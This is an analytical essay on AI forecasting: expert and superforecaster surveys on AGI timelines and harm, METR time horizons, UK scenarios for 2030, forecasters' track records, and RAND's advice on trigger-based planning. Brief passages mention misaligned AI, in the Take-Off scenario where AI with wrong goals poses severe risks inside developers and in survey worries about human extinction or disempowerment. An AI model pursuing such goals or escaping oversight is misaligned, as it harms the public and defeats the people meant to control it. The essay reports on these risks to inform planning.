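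Forecasts also depend on who answers the survey. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which experts gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050. The latest AI Impacts date falls within that range, although AI Impacts' own respondents said 2061 in 2016. Nobody knows yet whether any of these forecasts is right, so the older group can't be credited with foresight.

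### What the LEAP panel expects AI to do

The table's 2050 date comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey from April and May 2026. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The definition is demanding because a system that failed in a single occupation wouldn't meet it.

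The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. After accounting for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts' figures imply an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, reaching 50% in the late 2050s.

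Forecasters answering this question predict a vote, because the organisers need something they can score. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes how another question of this kind went wrong. A forecaster might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 30% of panelists to call it slow, and so put 30% on slow. A reader could mistake that for a 30% chance of slow progress, to which the forecaster actually assigns zero probability. The LEAP team corrected its description of the question but said the mistake didn't affect its main findings.

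*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* criticises the same question for offering only three descriptions of AI in 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. A respondent who expects something else has to pick the nearest one. The panel's forecasts of harm use two of these descriptions as conditions, so the objection applies to those forecasts too.

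The panel's forecasts for METR's time horizons are much easier to check. When the survey began, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

The longer-range forecasts are harder to reconcile with the trend. The median expert expected a model to reach eight hours at 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. In the experts' forecasts, the horizon doubles about every seven months as it rises from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, then about every three years as it rises to eight hours in 2030. The experts therefore expected progress to slow abruptly after eight months. If the horizon kept doubling every four months from the Mythos Preview result, it would reach eight hours by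 about the end of 2026. At seven months per doubling, it would do so in early 2027.

### Forecasts of harm

The same panel has also forecast harm directly, which few other sources do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which respondents estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among members of the public.

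Both expert groups gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031, and a 50% chance that it will happen by 2035. For the experts, this implies a chance of about 16% by 2031, 31% by 2035 and 62% by 2050, although multiplying medians from separate questions is only approximate. The implied chance of a first event stays at about 3% to 5% a year over the whole period. Computing capacity may grow 16-fold to 100-fold by 2031 alone, so a nearly constant yearly chance makes sense only if safeguards improve almost as fast as use grows. The forecasters may have expected that, or they may not have considered the volume of use at all.

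The threshold of 50 deaths is also much easier to reach than the threshold of $100 billion in damage. One badly controlled train could kill that many people, while $100 billion is about ten times the estimated cost of the NotPetya attack, so most of the probability probably comes from deaths. The forecasters most often expected cyberattacks or AI errors in critical infrastructure to cause the event, followed by military systems. The question doesn't separate hosted models from other AI.

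For cybercrime, the panel forecast the losses that victims report to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The table shows the experts' median forecasts.

| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Losses were $10.3 billion in 2022, so they doubled in three years. At that rate they would exceed $80 billion by 2031, which is above the experts' median forecast even for rapid AI progress, though they gave a 25% chance of $93 billion or more in that scenario. Many of them expected deception, such as deepfakes and personalised messages, to cause much of the increase. A provider can watch for deception on its own servers, but older and freely downloadable models are often good enough to write a convincing message.

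The median expert's forecast of an AI catastrophe depends heavily on the pace of AI progress. The median expert puts the chance that AI will cause more than 10% of the world's population to die within a five-year period by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. By 2100, the chance rises to 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. Forecasters agreed in their written explanations that faster progress leaves less time to adapt, but some thought that smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before anything so large could happen.

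AI Impacts' respondents gave higher figures for a broader outcome, that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median estimate was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and their average was 18.3%. The question had no deadline. More of them worried about nearer dangers, with 83% substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information and about 70% about dangerous groups using it to obtain tools such as engineered viruses, compared with about 45% about powerful AI with badly set goals.

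The MIT panel gave by far the highest near-term estimates. For 18 of the 24 types of risk, its average probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was at least 10% if governments and companies took no further action. With practical, affordable measures, five types of risk stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. LEAP's experts gave a probability of roughly 16% for a much less severe outcome, 50 deaths by 2031.

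Some of the difference comes from definitions. MIT counted more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage as catastrophic, but also the collapse of privacy or democratic norms, which some experts may think has already begun. Many of the 24 risks overlap, so the chance of at least one could be much lower than 85%. MIT also reports averages, while LEAP reports medians. If nine experts say 1% and one says 91%, the average is 10% and the median is 1%. These differences probably don't explain the whole gap, and who was surveyed must account for some of it.

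*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, comes closer to estimating how much safeguards help. In it, 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Even with models that capable, the estimate fell to 0.4% if developers kept them closed and well protected against misuse and governments made DNA suppliers screen their orders.

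The roughly fourfold reduction comes from two measures together, so the effect of hosting alone is unclear. The estimate also assumes that capable models stay closed. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by only a few months, so by 2028 most of the reduction may have to come from screening orders.

### The UK government's scenarios for 2030

Forecasts give the probability of an event, while scenarios describe a whole possible future. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) updates a set that the UK government first developed in 2023 with more than 70 experts. It starts with six important uncertainties: AI capability, who has access to models, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation. It then combines different outcomes for these into five consistent scenarios.

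The scenarios cover AI in general, so the last column is an inference about hosted models.

| Scenario | AI capability in 2030 | What happens | What it could mean for hosted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Few organisations adopt AI widely, and security measures contain most harms | Use grows slowly, and today's kinds of safeguard mostly cope |
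| Open Frontier | Same as Slow Burn | Adoption is significant, and security measures struggle with many harms | Much misuse moves to open-weight models, which hosts can't monitor |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | People still check most work, and international standards keep systems mostly secure | Use is very high, but people catch many of the errors |
| Transformation Economy | Same as Augmented Growth | AI does most tasks without people, and profits mostly go overseas | Use is very high with few human checks, and countries depend on foreign providers |
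| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Developers race and neglect safety, and AI with the wrong goals poses severe risks | The worst dangers may arise inside developers before customers get the models |

AI is equally capable in the Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios, but security works well in one and poorly in the other. Human checks differ in the same way between Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, which also share a level of AI capability. If these scenarios are plausible, even a perfect forecast of capability in 2030 would not be enough to predict the level of harm.

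The team left new UK government action out of the scenarios so that departments could use them to test their own policies. It expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI while slightly older capabilities become cheap and common. It also concludes that AI could cause serious harm even without dramatic gains in capability.

Bengio and colleagues consider a similar range plausible for 2030, from a plateau to dramatic acceleration. Progress could slow if data or energy runs short, or accelerate if AI speeds up AI research. Like the UK team, they don't say how likely each path is.

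### Why a scenario is not a probability

The team chooses how many scenarios to write, so being one of five does not give a scenario a 20% chance. The UK team rates each of its six uncertainties from 1 to 5, which allows 15,625 combinations. The original team had 32 combinations, cut them to 13 by removing those that made no sense, and had experts vote for the five most varied and informative, without asking which were most likely. The Centre for Future Generations also chose the five scenarios in *The future of AI* partly to provoke thought.

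Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to believe but less likely to come true. If a scenario depends on six independent developments, each with a 70% chance, the chance that all six happen is only 12%. The UK scenarios aren't mutually exclusive. The world could start in Slow Burn and move into Open Frontier, so the probabilities assigned to the scenarios needn't add up to 100%.

A provider can still use the scenarios to look for weaknesses in its plans. For example, a safety plan that relies on staff approving every important action would work in Augmented Growth but fail in Transformation Economy. The provider can find that weakness without knowing which scenario is more likely, though it needs some idea of the odds to decide how much to spend on fixing it.

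### Forecasts that were too cautious

The best recent test of AI forecasters comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores them on 38 questions that came due by mid-2025. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Superforecasters and experts both forecast AI progress badly. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts in the field 8.6%. Their Brier scores on that question were about 0.95 and 0.84, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50%. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, superforecasters had given the eventual result a 9.3% chance and experts 21.4%.

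Forecasters had also underestimated AI progress in an earlier test. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score on the MATH benchmark in June 2022. They predicted 12.7%, and the actual score was 50.3%. In the study of biological attacks, most participants thought language models wouldn't match the team of virologists until after 2030, but tests soon showed that an existing model, OpenAI's o3, already did. That mistake affected a forecast of harm, because the experts had estimated that the risk would be higher once models reached this level, which happened years earlier than they expected.

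LEAP's forecasts, like earlier ones, may underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating it. Statistical forecasts have also underestimated progress. For example, METR measured a 40-hour time horizon more than a year earlier than the projection by Whitfill and colleagues implied.

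### Forecasts that were too bold

Other famous AI forecasts erred in the opposite direction, expecting progress too soon. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, nearly 30 years after their deadline. In 1965 Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

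*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a fictional company that automates coding in early 2027 and reaches superhuman AI by the end of that year. When the group graded its predictions for 2025, it found that measurable progress had been about two-thirds as fast as predicted. If that pace continued, the automated coder would arrive in early 2028, about a year late. That error is fairly small for such a bold scenario, but the grading covers only the opening months. The dramatic events come later and depend on AI speeding up research.

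The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) moved its forecasts slightly earlier and described its evidence as noticeably better. The group's original model relied on METR's time horizons to predict when AI would automate coding, but METR can hardly measure the newest models' horizons with its older tasks.

Other forecasts, such as Epoch AI's projected count of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, now look too high because a trend slowed. Epoch AI's projection of capital spending has held up better. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters expected climate technologies such as machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to spread faster than they did.

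On this limited evidence, forecasters tend to underestimate AI's scores on tests and overestimate how quickly a new technology changes the world. Harm depends on both, so the errors could partly cancel out. A forecaster who corrected only for underestimating test scores would predict too much harm too soon. This pattern is not guaranteed to hold, however. The virology forecast predicted that AI would take longer than it did to gain the ability that the experts considered dangerous.

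### How accuracy falls with distance

Nearly all of these scored forecasts covered three years or less. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolved within about a year, and in the tournament their skill didn't carry over well to AI. Evidence about longer-range forecasts has to come from other fields.

Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the first superforecasters, and three colleagues published one of the few direct tests of long-range forecasting in 2023. In 1988 and 1997, experts had estimated the chances that countries would acquire nuclear weapons or that national borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear proliferation but not on borders, where accuracy also fell faster as the period got longer. Both subjects suit long forecasts because most countries neither build a bomb nor change their borders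 in a given decade, whereas AI in 2026 is not comparably stable.

Technology forecasts offer a more hopeful precedent. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. In a 2002 review, Richard Albright found that judges rated fewer than half of the forecasts as both good and on time, but about 80% of those in computing and communications. The forecasts in these fields probably did better because computing power got cheaper at a steady rate throughout the period.

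That supports basing a long forecast on compute trends, as long as the trends last. It gives less support to forecasts of harm. Someone in 1967 who correctly foresaw cheap home computers couldn't have estimated the cost of ransomware in 2017, because that also depended on the internet, digital currencies and the choices of criminals. Forecasts of what hosted AI will do in 2046 have the same problem.

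### RAND's criticisms, and planning with triggers

Sarma and colleagues, in their 2026 review for RAND, describe AI forecasting as immature. Too few forecasts have resolved to show which methods or forecasters deserve trust. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and some test questions leak into training data, so a benchmark can stop being a useful measure before a forecast tied to it comes due. Sarma and colleagues also note that people in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions, so better data alone may not resolve their disagreements.

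The review has its own limits. Language models drafted most of its text, and the human team had to correct invented citations and overconfident claims. It summarises other people's work. It also mostly assumes that investment and progress will continue, although it considers another AI slump possible.

Sarma and colleagues also list the problem of reflexivity, which means that forecasts change what they predict. A forecast of rapid progress can persuade investors to pay for more data centres, which makes rapid progress more likely. A forecast of an AI-enabled epidemic can persuade governments to screen DNA orders, which makes the epidemic less likely. If the epidemic never happens, the forecast will look wrong even though it was useful. This makes forecasts of harm especially hard to score.

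RAND advises using forecasts to structure plans. Military planners prepare for events that are plausible and serious without first agreeing on the odds, and the review recommends doing the same for AI, including for very rapid progress. It also recommends asking forecasters conditional questions, because a government can't judge from a 20% chance of disaster whether a particular policy would reduce it. The study of biological attacks included such a question, about how much safeguards would lower the risk.

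The plans should include triggers, which are observable events that make planners reconsider their assumptions. One of RAND's examples is an AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own. If the length of the tasks that models can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow from one working week to four in about seven months. The other example is AI automating more than half of AI research. The share of research that Claude leads at Anthropic, a slightly different measure, would pass half in early 2027 if it kept rising linearly.

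Both triggers could therefore be met in 2027, long before the five-year forecast date. A trigger is useful only if someone has already decided what to do when it is met. For instance, a host might commit that once its agents can complete a month's work, it will test longer before each release or keep agents off live systems until outsiders have checked its monitoring. Governments could set triggers for incidents as well as capability, but developers would have to find and report incidents much faster than they did in 2026.
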